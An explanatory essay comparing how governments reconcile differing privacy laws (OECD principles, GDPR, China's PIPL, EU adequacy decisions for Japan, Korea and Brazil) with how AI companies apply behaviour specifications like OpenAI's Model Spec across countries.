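# What cross-border privacy harmonization teaches about global norms for AI behaviour

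## What do privacy laws have to do with how an AI model behaves?

Privacy laws limit what organisations may do with information about people. Behaviour specifications are a newer kind of document, in which an AI company describes how its models should act. Both affect how a chatbot should answer when someone asks it about another person. Governments have spent almost fifty years trying to reconcile their different privacy laws, and AI companies, which now apply their specifications in nearly every country at once, may be able to learn from that effort.

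Suppose users in Munich, Los Angeles and Tokyo each give the same chatbot a neighbour's full name and ask whether the neighbour has ever committed a crime. Each neighbour committed one decades ago, served the sentence and has lived quietly since. Old news reports with the name are still online. Courts in all three countries have ruled on closely related questions and reached different conclusions.

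The German case concerned a man who shot two people dead on a yacht in 1981. He received a life sentence in 1982 and left prison in 2002. The magazine *Der Spiegel* had put its old articles in a free online archive, and a search for his name returned the ones about him near the top. The Federal Constitutional Court, in *Domestic fundamental rights remain the primary standard of review* (2019), gave particular weight to the passage of time. The court said that nobody has an absolute right to be forgotten, and it wanted the original texts to stay as accessible as possible. But it found that the lower court should have considered whether the magazine had to shield the articles from searches for the man's name after he complained.

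California's highest court reached the opposite result in *Gates v. Discovery Communications* (2004). Steve Gates had gone to prison after admitting in 1992 that he was an accessory after the fact to a contract killing, meaning that he helped after the crime. A television documentary retold the crime in 2001. Gates said that he had lived an obscure and lawful life since his release, and he held a court's certificate of rehabilitation. The court ruled that he could not sue for invasion of privacy over true facts that the producers had taken from public court records. In 1971 the same court had sided with a former truck hijacker. It reasoned then, much as the German court had, that after eleven years his name was arguably no longer news and he deserved the chance of a new life. It dropped that position for public court records because the US Supreme Court had since ruled that free speech protects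 their accurate publication.

In Japan, police arrested a man in November 2011 for paying for sex with a child, and he was fined the next month. Reports of the arrest appeared in searches for his name and prefecture. The Supreme Court of Japan, in its *Decision concerning a case in which a person can demand a search* (2017), listed factors to weigh, including the harm to the person, his social position and what had changed since the articles appeared. A search company must delete results only if the interest in privacy clearly outweighs the reasons for showing them. The court refused to order deletion, even though the man had a family, a job and no later offence, because it considered child prostitution a matter of continuing public interest.

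These cases differ in their facts as well as their law. The Japanese justices ruled little more than five years after the arrest, so their refusal is weak evidence of what a Tokyo court would decide about the neighbour. The defendants were an archive, a broadcaster and a search company, and it is unclear how far the reasoning applies to a chatbot, which composes its own sentences.

The chatbot's developer has to decide this in advance. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) forbids its models to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is already online. What counts as private depends partly on context, and public figures get less protection. No user or business customer can switch the rule off. It is unclear whether an old conviction in a public court file counts as private, since the examples under the rule concern phone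 numbers, home addresses and similar details. Any broadcaster in Los Angeles may air the name of the person convicted, but a German court might make an archive hide it. A model that follows one rule everywhere will therefore either withhold the name from users in Los Angeles or give it to users in Munich.

### What a data protection law regulates

A data protection law, often called a privacy law, governs how organisations may collect, use, share and keep personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The three rulings above rest on other grounds, such as the German constitution's protection of personality and the American law of civil wrongs. But a conviction attached to a name is also personal data, so data protection law applies to it in any country where such a law covers the organisation holding it.

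The best-known privacy law is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It requires organisations to have a legal ground for using personal data and to keep that data accurate and secure. People can ask to see, correct or erase what an organisation holds about them. Each country has an independent authority that investigates complaints and can order changes. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 4% of its global annual turnover, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre notes in its account of a Norwegian case.

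A complaint against OpenAI shows how a law about data can become a rule about a model's behaviour. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It described a man who had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed for him with Norway's data protection authority, relies on the GDPR's duty of accuracy. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the output, to restrict the use of his data during the investigation and to consider a fine. It also asked for an order that OpenAI "fine-tune" the model (adjust it by further training) until it produced accurate results about him. With such an order, a privacy regulator would be telling a company how its model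 should behave, under a law written largely without chatbots in mind.

The complaint concerns a false paragraph about a man living in Norway, but much of it is about which regulator should handle the case. Under the GDPR, a company with a main office in Europe deals chiefly with the authority of the country where that office is, and OpenAI had opened an office in Dublin in September 2023. noyb argued that staff at the Irish subsidiary mostly sold the product while people in San Francisco made the decisions about the model, so Norway's authority could act by itself.

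Transferring data abroad creates the same problem on a larger scale. A state can regulate the organisations within its reach, but once a company copies personal data to a computer in another country, that country's laws apply too. The second country may permit uses that the first forbids, or its police may demand records that the first country's law requires the company to keep confidential. States therefore attach conditions to the export of data (the GDPR allows it only under certain safeguards), and a company with users in a hundred countries can face many sets of conditions. Chatbots routinely involve such transfers, because a question typed in Trondheim may be sent to a data centre on another continent.

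Many countries have eased the problem somewhat by modelling their laws on the GDPR, which McGruer, in *Privacy, AI and the need for a coherent global baseline*, describes as the standard on which global compliance has largely rested. McGruer works for a technology industry association that favours looser rules for AI, but his worry that the baseline can change is fair. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, and countries that worked hard to copy the old text could end up with laws that no longer match it. EU governments announced their position on 21 October 2026, in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and still have to negotiate with the European Parliament.

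### What a behaviour specification is, and how it reaches the model

A behaviour specification is a developer's written account of how its AI models should act, which the developer uses in training and evaluation. OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024, and Anthropic calls its document a constitution. Some of the rules are red lines, which no customer, user or government partner may switch off. Others are defaults, which the model follows unless instructed otherwise. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A hard boundary prohibits the model from helping someone make a bomb. The model avoids abuse by default, but users can generally get insulting jokes about themselves if they ask for them.

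A written rule affects a model's behaviour only if the developer puts it into effect. Developers have three main ways to do this, and some are easier to vary by country than others.

Training shapes a model's behaviour most deeply. The developer shows the model examples of good answers or scores the answers it produces, and the process adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the answers the developer wants more likely. OpenAI lists several reasons why its models fall short of the Model Spec: training lags behind changes to the text, it sometimes teaches the wrong thing by accident, it cannot cover every situation, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that lead it to wrong answers elsewhere. Since a company normally serves one trained model to users in many countries, behaviour learned in training carries over to all of them.

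The system prompt is quicker to change. It is a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model. The model receives it along with the user's words, but the user usually does not see it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record a system prompt update in January 2026 that made one ChatGPT model more conversational. A company could likewise add an instruction about old convictions for German users only.

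Filters are software separate from the model that checks the request or the draft answer and blocks it if it matches something forbidden, such as a particular name. OpenAI mentions this kind of blocking and monitoring but treats it as beyond the scope of its specification, so anyone who judges a chatbot by its published rules may miss it. A refusal to the user in Munich could come from training, a hidden instruction or a filter, and only the last two are easy to confine to Germany.

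### Four ways of reconciling rules

Governments have tried four broad ways of living with privacy laws that differ. Each has a possible counterpart for the question about the neighbour.

| Way of reconciling rules | In privacy law | For the neighbour's conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Common principles | The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted shared privacy guidelines in 1980 | All three countries endorse a principle, such as accuracy, and each applies it in its own way |
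| Recognition of another country's law | In an adequacy decision, the European Commission finds that a country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely | Japan accepts a chatbot that meets German rules, without a second check |
| Certification of companies | Companies can volunteer for the Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR), which began in APEC, the Asia-Pacific forum | An approved auditor examines the developer, and all three countries trust the certificate |
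| Separate treatment by territory | Data localization laws make companies store or process data inside a country, or limit sending it abroad | The chatbot refuses in Munich and answers in Los Angeles |

Principles, recognition and certification all help a company run one product across borders. Separate treatment gives that up to fit each country's law more closely, and for a chatbot it also depends on knowing where the user is. Governments mix these methods freely, as the German murder case shows. EU law gives member states some discretion over how to reconcile press freedom with privacy, and the Federal Constitutional Court applied German rights within the limits set by EU rights. So even in the EU, which has a shared body of law and a common top court, governments chose not to settle this question with a single answer.

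### The question, and why the comparison is uncertain

These privacy cases bear on whether one text can govern how an AI model behaves everywhere and, if so, how detailed that text can be. All three courts accepted that people have some interest in keeping embarrassing facts about their past from circulating. The German and Japanese courts also agreed that a judge should weigh that interest against the public's, case by case. The Californian court had done the same in 1971, but by 2004 it no longer would for facts from public court records. A rule as specific as "do not name anyone whose conviction is more than twenty years old" would have satisfied none of them. Three cases cannot establish a pattern, but they suggest that agreement decreases as rules become more specific.

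A chatbot cannot stop at general principles that are easy to agree on, because it has to give the user some answer. It also has much less information than a judge. The German man first wrote to the magazine in 2009 and got his ruling in 2019, after courts had studied his circumstances at length. A model replies in seconds and, as OpenAI acknowledges, rarely knows the user's full situation, let alone the neighbour's.

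The comparison with privacy law has real weaknesses. A legislature can claim to speak for its citizens and can back its privacy laws with fines, whereas an AI company writes its own specification and does not break the law merely by departing from it. Companies also move faster. OpenAI revised the Model Spec four times between September 2025 and August 2026, according to its release notes, while EU governments needed eleven months to agree a negotiating position on changes to the GDPR. A company can also create a uniform text simply by publishing one, which no group of states can do. For AI models, the hard part comes afterwards, when governments and users in other countries decide whether to tolerate that text.

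The other weakness is scope. Protecting people's privacy is one of dozens of rules in the Model Spec, alongside rules on weapons, political persuasion, sexual content, self-harm and tone of voice. In *Lessons from GDPR for AI Policymaking*, Wolff, Lehr and Yoo (2024) say the problems of AI regulation are much broader, more complex and more uncertain than those the GDPR was meant to solve. They were writing about state regulation, specifically the draft EU AI Act, but the point applies at least as strongly to the Model Spec, which covers almost anything a user might ask. They also describe how the release of ChatGPT led European lawmakers to change that draft significantly in less than a year. Privacy regulators had decades to work out what they were regulating, and they still disagree about some cases.

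## Which privacy rules did countries come to share, and where do they still differ?

Those decades began in 1972, when the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study computerised records about people. HEW published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* in July 1973. The privacy group EPIC, in *The Code of Fair Information Practices*, regards the report's five principles as the committee's central contribution. Under these principles, no organisation should keep a system of personal records whose existence is secret. People should be able to find out what is in their record and how the organisation uses it. They should be able to stop the organisation from using it for a purpose they did not agree to, and to correct or contest the contents. Anyone holding such records should make sure they are reliable and guard them against misuse. The computer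 maker Control Data endorsed all five principles in a statement that Creative Computing (1976) reprinted. Endorsing them was easy for the company because they set no deadlines, fees or fines.

European governments were working on the same problem. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted resolutions on it in 1973 and 1974. Negri-Ribalta, Sanchez Chamorro and colleagues (2026) recount in *Comparing and Conceptualizing Data Protection Requirements Worldwide for Privacy Regulatory Compliance* that most of its members had privacy laws by the late 1970s, but the laws did not match. This made it harder to send data across borders. The OECD held a symposium on the subject in 1977, set up a group of experts and issued its non-binding guidelines in 1980. The Council of Europe wanted binding rules, so in 1981 it put similar principles, in somewhat different words,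 into a treaty, Convention 108. Countries outside Europe can also join, and Mercer (2020), in *The Limitations of European Data Protection As A Model*, counted six African countries that had signed on.

In *OECD Guidelines*, the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls the OECD's eight principles perhaps the most widely accepted privacy principles. APEC kept most of their content when it wrote its own framework in 2005.

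| OECD principle | What organisations should do | Closest APEC principle |
|---|---|---|
| Collection limitation | Collect data within limits, by lawful and fair means | Collection limitation |
| Data quality | Keep data relevant, accurate and up to date | Integrity |
| Purpose specification | Settle the purpose by the time of collection | Notice, in part |
| Use limitation | Keep to that purpose, unless the person consents or the law allows otherwise | Uses of personal information |
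| Security safeguards | Protect data against loss and misuse | Security safeguards |
| Openness | Be open about what data they hold and why | Notice |
| Individual participation | Let people see and challenge data about themselves | Access and correction |
| Accountability | Answer for following the other principles | Accountability |

APEC added two principles. "Preventing harm" ties the strength of protection to the damage that misuse could do, and "choice" gives people a say over their data where appropriate. APEC also included purpose specification in its rules on notice and use. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues describe the two lists as not that different. APEC later based its CBPR certification on its own list.

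The wording left a lot open. The OECD (2013) revision kept the eight principles. It lets an organisation use data for a new purpose "by the authority of law", so any government can widen the exception by passing a law. Organisations should collect data with the person's knowledge or consent "where appropriate", but the principle does not define when that is. Governments may make exceptions for national security, sovereignty and public policy if they keep them few and make them public. The OECD presented all this as a minimum that countries could add to. Governments with very different ideas about privacy could therefore endorse the same text.

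### How many countries have a privacy law

Greenleaf counted 172 countries that had enacted a data privacy law by March 2025, starting with Sweden in 1973 (*172 countries with data privacy laws*, 2025). On average, 3.3 countries a year have enacted their first such law, and 5.4 a year since 2020. Writing for the IAPP at about the same time, Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey counted 144 countries with such laws in effect (*Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*).

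Different counting rules can produce a gap of that size. Greenleaf counts enacted laws, whereas the IAPP counts laws in effect, and governments often give organisations a year or more to prepare before a law takes effect. The IAPP also counts only comprehensive laws, so it leaves out the United States, where separate laws cover particular industries and states. A broader count could include the United States for its Privacy Act of 1974, which covers federal agencies. Treating self-governing territories such as Jersey as countries also raises the total. It is unclear how much of the gap each rule explains.

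A count of privacy laws treats strict and weak laws the same. In *Global data privacy laws 2025*, Greenleaf (2025) found that 12 more countries had adopted such laws in 2023 and 2024, but concluded for the first time in nine such surveys that revisions of existing laws matter more than new ones. Revisions can make countries' laws more similar or more different. Apacible-Bernardo and Bushey report that Malaysia gave companies 72 hours to report a data breach, the same deadline as the GDPR, while Peru gave them 48 hours.

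### Why China's law resembles Europe's

In 1992 the political scientist Colin Bennett proposed five reasons why privacy laws converge. Computers may pose the same problems everywhere and push lawmakers towards the same answers (technological determinism). Governments may copy each other's laws (emulation). Experts from several countries may form a community and take its ideas home (elite networking). An international organisation may lead its members to adopt common rules (harmonisation), or a powerful state may make others conform to its law (penetration). Greenleaf later added a sixth, the economic force of multinational companies.

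China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 closely resembles the GDPR, even though China's political system is very different from the EU's. Li and Chen (2024) compared the two laws in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*. Both define personal data as information about an "identified or identifiable" person, give people rights to see, correct, delete and move their data, and require organisations to assess risky uses in advance and report breaches. Both also apply to foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the territory the law covers, or analyse those people's behaviour. Li and Chen found no such wording in earlier Chinese legislation, so the resemblance is unlikely to be a coincidence.

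Technology explains little of this. It may explain why China wanted a law on personal data at all, but the United States has the same technology and had no comprehensive federal law when the IAPP made its count. Harmonisation can explain the general principles, which go back to the OECD and Convention 108, but not the passages on foreign companies, which first appeared in the European Commission's 2012 proposal for the GDPR.

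Penetration doesn't explain China's case any better. The EU can encourage a country to copy its law by offering free data flows in return, but neither side has seriously discussed this for China, and Li and Chen think Chinese state surveillance makes EU approval unrealistic. China also had less to gain from approval because it exports few digital services to Europe. Multinational companies are an unlikely source of pressure too, since Google and Facebook have left the Chinese market and the state tightly controls domestic technology companies.

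Emulation and elite networking better explain China's borrowing from European privacy law. Chinese legal scholars draft bills, sometimes on commission from the state, and many of them know European law well. Zhou Hanhua led a 2005 draft that followed the principles and individual rights in the EU's older privacy directive. Wu Xiaoling's 2017 draft borrowed from the recently adopted GDPR. Li and Chen accept that the drafters learned from Europe, but they doubt that the government looked up to it. Chinese policy insists on "cyber sovereignty", the idea that a state should control its own digital infrastructure without outside interference. China also copied less of the GDPR than a government that simply admired it would have.

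Countries still differ mainly in what the state may do. Independent authorities enforce the GDPR, while China's lead regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, is also an office of the Communist Party. It controls most exports of data as well. The GDPR and China's privacy law both bar organisations from keeping data longer than they need it, but in China any administrative regulation can create an exception. China's law also forbids handling personal data in ways that harm national security.

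Li and Chen compare China's borrowing to a spacecraft that swings past a planet to pick up speed on its way elsewhere. In their account, China used a respected and technically mature text to pass a law quickly and give it legitimacy, and will apply that law for its own ends. The theory fits the law's text, but outsiders see little of how China makes its laws, so Li and Chen had to infer its motives largely from what the drafters copied and left out. Professors who copied what they knew, and ministries that then defended their powers, might have produced much the same law without any strategy.

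### What 21 laws have in common

Negri-Ribalta and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on which rules countries share. They interviewed 70 legal experts from G20 members and several other countries, and checked 21 privacy laws for several dozen requirements. They excluded Russia because of sanctions, and left American law out of the comparison of laws because the US has no general federal privacy statute. They counted a requirement as common if at least 14 of the 21 laws contained it, but relaxed this threshold for two kinds of compliance paperwork that they considered too important to leave out.

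The 21 laws share many rules. All define personal data as information about an identified or identifiable person, and all give people the right to be informed, see their data, correct it and have it deleted. All allow consent as a ground for using data, require security measures and provide for an authority that hears complaints. Twenty let people withdraw consent, and nineteen clearly single out sensitive data, such as health records, for stricter treatment.

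Other rights had spread much less. Only eight laws fully provide a right to move data from one service to another, ten a general right to object to its use, and eleven a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Twelve let organisations use data without consent if they have a "legitimate interest" in doing so. Deadlines for answering a person's request vary widely. Organisations have 72 hours in Indonesia, 15 days in Brazil and a month under the GDPR, while Japan requires only that they act without delay.

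The study's counts also allow a rough test of the suggestion from the three court cases, that agreement decreases as rules become more specific.

| General requirement | Laws out of 21 | A more specific rule on the same matter | Laws out of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can see their data | 21 | They can do so free of charge, without limits | 8 |
| Organisations must publish a privacy notice | 21 | The notice states how long they keep the data | 6 |
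| Data may go abroad under conditions | 21 | Standard contract terms are one way to meet them | 10 |
| Consent is a ground for using data | 21 | Consent is the normal ground and others are exceptions | 7 |
| Organisations must report data breaches | 20 | They must report them to the authority | 16 |

Some of this decline is bound to happen, because the laws that grant free access are a subset of those that grant access. Only the size of the drop is informative, and it ranges from four laws to 15. Some quite specific rules have also spread widely. Twenty laws require consent to be informed and explicit, and 17 provide for a data protection officer, a named person inside the organisation who oversees compliance. Both rules are in the GDPR, so specific rules can evidently spread if lawmakers have a model text to copy. The pattern from the court cases is therefore a tendency at most.

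Laws that use the same word can impose different duties, and "erasure" is the clearest case. In all 21 laws, it covers data that an organisation no longer needs or should never have had. Under the GDPR, it also includes the right to be forgotten, which can mean hiding true information that someone else has lawfully published. The German murderer wanted this from *Der Spiegel*'s archive. Experts from Latin America, Canada, Japan and elsewhere told Negri-Ribalta and colleagues that their countries lacked this wider right or understood it differently. A Latin American expert called the GDPR's version nonsense for the region and described the local reaction as "Wow! Censorship!" The study links such views to the region's experience of dictatorship. Another expert thought the right would probably conflict with the First Amendment, which protects free speech in the US.

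Terms for legal roles cause similar trouble. In English translations of China's law, a "handler" of personal information is the organisation that decides how to use it. In South Korea, according to one expert, a handler is an employee who works with the data under the supervision of such an organisation. A company that used one compliance manual in both countries could assign the same duties to an organisation in China and an individual employee in South Korea.

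The study probably overstates how much the world agrees on. Its checklist was based mainly on the GDPR, so requirements that Europeans never thought of were less likely to be included. The study acknowledges this possible bias, although it tested the checklist with lawyers from several continents and added items along the way. It also left out the United States, a large dissenter. In one respect the counts may understate agreement, because some rules appear in other statutes. Only 12 of the 21 laws deal with children's data, but 43 of the 70 experts said that their country had some provision for it.

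*Local Privacy Laws in a Globalized World* (Sharma, Myers and colleagues, 2026) partly fills both gaps by comparing six laws that cover about 38% of the world's population: the GDPR and those of California, India, China, South Africa and Brazil. None of the six grants all ten of the rights compared. India and China let people name someone to exercise their data rights after death, and California forbids companies to punish customers for using their privacy rights, for instance by charging them more. The comparison found neither right in the GDPR. All of these governments accept that children need more protection, but the laws disagree about when children can consent for themselves, and companies have to build a specific age into their software. Brazil sets the age at 12, China at 14 and India at 18, while the GDPR sets it at 16 and allows member states to go as low as 13.

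The comparison contains mistakes, so its broad contrasts are safer to use than its scores. According to the text, Californians have no right to deletion, but the tables list one. India has eight of the ten rights in the text but only six in the table.

### One principle of consent, three rules

Suppose a large online shop with customers in Munich, Los Angeles and Shanghai wants to sell their purchase histories to an advertising company.

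In Munich, the shop needs a legal ground before it does anything with the customer's data. If it relies on consent, it must clearly explain this particular use, and the customer must actively agree to it, for example by ticking a box. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. The GDPR also offers other, equally valid grounds. One is legitimate interest, which requires the shop to weigh its interest against the customer's, and the shop would struggle to justify the sale that way.

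In Los Angeles, the shop can collect and sell the histories without asking. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires it to display a clear link labelled "Do Not Sell My Personal Information" and to stop selling the data of anyone who uses it. Lawyers call this opt-out consent, and the German arrangement opt-in consent. California also requires opt-in consent to sell the data of anyone under 16, from a parent if the child is under 13 and otherwise from the child.

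The shop must also ask first in Shanghai. Consent there has to be voluntary, explicit and based on full knowledge, and China's law has no general ground of legitimate interest that the shop could use instead. The two opt-in laws also differ when the purchases reveal something sensitive, such as an illness. The GDPR then requires "explicit" consent and the Chinese law "separate" consent. Li and Chen point out that neither law defines its term, so regulators and courts must work out the difference.

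California, Germany and China differ on what should happen when a customer expresses no preference about the sale of their data. Businesses in California can sell it, while Germany and China do not treat silence as consent. Yet all three governments could say that they respect people's choice, in line with APEC's principle, and that they require consent where appropriate, in line with the OECD's.

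South Africa uses opt-in for sensitive data and opt-out for direct marketing, according to Sharma and colleagues. Negri-Ribalta and colleagues found that consent is the normal ground for using personal data in Canada, Argentina and Colombia, and that an organisation needs a specific reason to use any other. AI companies face a similar question whenever they write a default into a behaviour specification, because a principle such as "respect the user's choices" does not settle what the model should do for a user who has made none.

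### Culture, legal tradition or state interest

The differences could come from people's values, the history of their legal systems or their governments' aims. These causes are hard to separate because countries that differ in one usually differ in the others.

Sanford and Yasseri (2021), in *The Kaleidoscope of Privacy*, looked for national privacy cultures in more than 3,000 news articles about the GDPR, published in France, Germany, the UK and the US between May 2016 and June 2018. They used software that finds themes from words that tend to occur together. They read the themes as matching a division scholars had already described, in which France and Germany treat privacy as a fundamental right, while the UK and the US protect it as far as that suits commerce. Sanford and Yasseri also cite earlier work by Milberg and colleagues, which found that cultures uncomfortable with uncertainty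 accept more privacy regulation.

This is weak evidence that culture causes the legal differences. French and German outlets published far more about the GDPR, but it was their readers' own law, while Britain had voted to leave the EU and the United States had never been a member. Sanford and Yasseri also based their description of the four cultures largely on writing about constitutions and statutes, so it already mixes culture with legal tradition. The UK fits a cultural explanation especially poorly. Its privacy culture supposedly resembles the American one, yet it kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, which its years of membership explain better than its culture does.

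The case for legal tradition is stronger, at least for the United States. Mercer explains the American approach with a distinction from legal theory. In Europe a person has a claim over data about herself, so a company needs a justification for using it, whereas in the United States a company is at liberty to use personal data unless a specific law forbids it. Europe's opt-in rules and America's opt-out rules follow naturally from these starting points. The Californian court's change of position on old convictions also points to law, because free speech rulings can explain it even if Californians cared as much about rehabilitation as before. Lawmakers still have room to act within a legal tradition, as California did when it passed a broad privacy law. Mercer thinks commercial interests matter too, because companies in places that start from liberty are more likely to lobby for permissive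 rules, and governments there are more likely to listen.

In Canada, only Quebec has a right to be forgotten, according to an expert interviewed by Negri-Ribalta and colleagues. National interest is an unlikely cause of the difference, because Quebec shares a federal government with the other provinces. Quebec has both a French-speaking majority and a legal system of French origin, and this case doesn't let us tell which of the two matters.

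State interest best explains China's departures from the GDPR. From the late 1980s until 2009, Chinese law protected privacy only if someone's reputation had suffered, which some scholars trace to a cultural association of privacy with shameful secrets. But China's 2021 law gives individuals rights close to Europe's, which one would not expect if culture were the main force. It differs from the GDPR on who enforces those rights, when the state may make exceptions, and how data leaves the country. Democratic governments can also be concerned with state security. Finland's 1987 privacy law referred to it, though the law that replaced it in 1999 did not.

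A similar split appears in Southeast Asia. *Global norms and regional innovation* (Le, Tran and Nguyen, 2025) compared Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam. Rules on consent and individual rights have spread widely, but data localization and the design of the regulator remain contested. The six countries differ greatly in religion, legal history and political system, yet the disputes concentrate on matters that affect the power of the state. Le and colleagues are more cautious, and credit a mixture of constitutional traditions, development priorities and governments' capacity to enforce rules.

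No single cause explains all the differences. Free speech law and memories of censorship explain much of the resistance to the right to be forgotten, while state interest explains much of the disagreement over regulators and data exports. Culture may well matter to both, but the evidence for it is the weakest, partly because these researchers studied statutes, lawyers and newspapers and did not ask ordinary residents what they wanted. A government may keep powers over data that its citizens don't want it to have. An AI company that used national laws as a guide to local values could therefore adapt its model to the government's preferences, mistaking them for its users'.

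## How does the EU decide that another country's protection is good enough?

The European Commission decides whether a country outside the EU protects personal data well enough for the data to flow there freely. That country's privacy law can differ from the EU's in many details and still protect people about equally well, so the Commission has to judge which differences matter. If it finds the protection good enough, it issues an adequacy decision, and a company in Munich can then send its customer records to that country as easily as to Paris. *Cross-Border ‘Data Adequacy’ Frameworks under GATS Article VII* (Saluste, 2025) listed 15 countries and territories with such a decision, including the United States, Israel and the Faroe Islands. Brazil joined them in January 2026. More than a hundred other countries have a privacy law but no EU approval.

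### The test and the procedure

Article 45 of the GDPR requires the Commission to look well beyond a country's privacy law. The Commission must examine the rule of law, respect for human rights, court decisions, and the power of police and intelligence agencies to obtain personal data. People whose data has left the EU must be able to enforce their rights, in court if necessary. The country also needs at least one independent authority that enforces its data protection rules. The Commission considers the country's treaty commitments as well, and it checks the rules on sending data onward to a further country, because without them a company could route European data through an approved country to one that hardly protects it.

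EU legislation did not define an adequate level of protection, so the EU's top court, the Court of Justice, did so in 2015. It ruled that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's but need not be identical. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/179* (2026), which recognised Brazil's protection as adequate, explains how the European Commission applies this test. A country may protect people by different means if these work in practice. The Commission judges the system as a whole rather than comparing it with EU law rule by rule.

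The European Commission's *Adequacy decisions* sets out a formal procedure with four steps. The Commission proposes a decision, the European Data Protection Board gives an opinion, representatives of the member states vote, and the Commission adopts the decision. The Board consists mainly of the member states' data protection authorities. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, can later ask the Commission to change or withdraw a decision if they think the Commission exceeded its powers.

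In practice, the Commission has most of the control. Lynskey, Murphy and Nolan (2025), in *Digital Empire or Digital Fiefdoms?*, examined 15 decisions and found that expert advice counts for less than it used to. Under the EU's older privacy directive, the Board's predecessor dealt with foreign governments directly. It wrote to Israel, for example, about the reforms it wanted. The Board now tends to give its opinion after the Commission has largely settled the matter with the other government. The presidents of the United States and the Commission announced an agreement in principle on the current American arrangement in March 2022, and the Board gave its opinion in February 2023. The Commission does not have to follow the Board's opinions. National representatives can block a decision, but by 2025 they had never done so.

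The Commission must review each decision at least every four years and watch for changes in between. If protection has fallen too far, the Commission must suspend, amend or repeal the decision and talk to the other government about a remedy. Reviews have often run late. The Commission did not finish reviewing the 11 pre-GDPR decisions until January 2024, more than five and a half years after the GDPR began to apply. It confirmed all 11 without formally consulting the Board.

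### What companies do without a decision

Companies can still send data to a country that the Commission has not recognised, but it takes more work. Most use standard contractual clauses, contract terms that the Commission has approved in advance. The company in the EU and the recipient abroad sign them, and the recipient promises to protect the data to a European standard. A multinational can instead adopt binding corporate rules for transfers within its group. The GDPR also has exceptions for particular situations, such as when the person consents to the transfer.

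An adequacy decision can cover every organisation in a country, as Saluste points out, whereas the clauses cover only the companies that sign them. However they are drafted, the clauses also cannot bind an intelligence agency, because they are a contract between two companies. Since a 2020 ruling by the Court of Justice, the exporter itself has had to check whether the other country's law and practice allow the recipient to keep its promises. A small firm in Munich may therefore have to assess a foreign legal system, a task that takes the Commission months or years.

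### Japan's separate rules for European data

The Commission recognised Japan in January 2019, and Japan recognised the EU at the same time. Japan's privacy law was already close to the GDPR but fell short in several places. Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, addressed these gaps without rewriting the statute by issuing Supplementary Rules that apply only to personal data received from the EU under the decision. The rules are in the annex to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/419* (2019).

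| Matter | Japanese law in 2019 | Extra rule for data from the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Special care for race, creed, medical history, criminal record and similar details | The same care for sex life, sexual orientation and trade union membership |
| Access and correction | No such rights over data due for deletion within six months | The rights apply however soon the company plans to delete the data |
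| Purpose | A recipient specifies its own purpose and keeps to it | That purpose must fall within the one for which the company received the data |
| Sending data to a third country | Allowed with consent, to an approved country, under equivalent safeguards or to a certified recipient | Certification alone is not enough, and consent must be informed |

Suppose an engineer works in Munich for a Japanese car parts maker, which sends its Tokyo head office a personnel file showing that she belongs to a trade union. The head office must treat her union membership as sensitive, but doesn't have to do the same for a colleague hired in Osaka. If it wants a payroll firm in Vietnam to process both files, it generally has to get the Munich engineer's informed consent or bind the firm by contract to an equivalent level of protection. A certificate under an international scheme such as CBPR would be enough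 for the Osaka file but not for hers. The company therefore has to track which records came from Europe.

The extra rules are binding, and both the regulator and the Japanese courts can enforce them. Japan's government also gave written assurances about when its police and security agencies could obtain the data. If companies ignore the rules or the government breaks its assurances, the European Commission can suspend the decision.

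This method let two governments connect their systems without agreeing on everything. It leaves out press organisations, professional writers, universities, religious bodies and political bodies when they use data for those activities, so Japan and Germany, for instance, did not have to agree on how long a newspaper archive may name a convicted person. The method also gives people in Japan less protection under Japanese law than it gives Europeans.

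How well the arrangement works in practice is less clear. Lynskey and colleagues note that the Board still had "a number of concerns" about the draft, but the Commission went ahead. The Commission was supposed to evaluate the decision within two years, but it published its first review in April 2023, more than four years after adopting the decision.

### Korea and Brazil

The Commission used the same method for South Korea in December 2021. It recognised Korea's Personal Information Protection Act together with a set of extra rules for data from the EU. Korea has since amended the act twice, and some of the extra rules have become part of the general law. According to the European Commission's *first review of the functioning of the adequacy decision* (July 2026), Korea's regulator will revoke two of the extra rules and part of a third because they are no longer needed. One of them limited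 the onward transfer of European data, and Koreans now have similar protection for their own data.

Korea also gave people a general right to withdraw consent and a right to refuse certain automated decisions or ask for an explanation of them. Rights over automated decisions are among the GDPR's less widely copied rules. In November 2026 the European Data Protection Board welcomed the changes and supported the Commission's plan to hold reviews every four years instead of every three (*EDPB adopts statement on review of the Republic of Korea adequacy*).

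Korea's experience suggests that rules written to satisfy a foreign partner can later spread to everyone in the country. It is hard to say how much the EU caused this. Korea's regulator consulted the Commission closely when it adapted the extra rules, but Korean lawmakers may have wanted stronger privacy anyway. The Commission also has a reason to present its own policy as a success. It urged the regulator to carry out random checks, which are needed to be sure that companies follow the extra rules.

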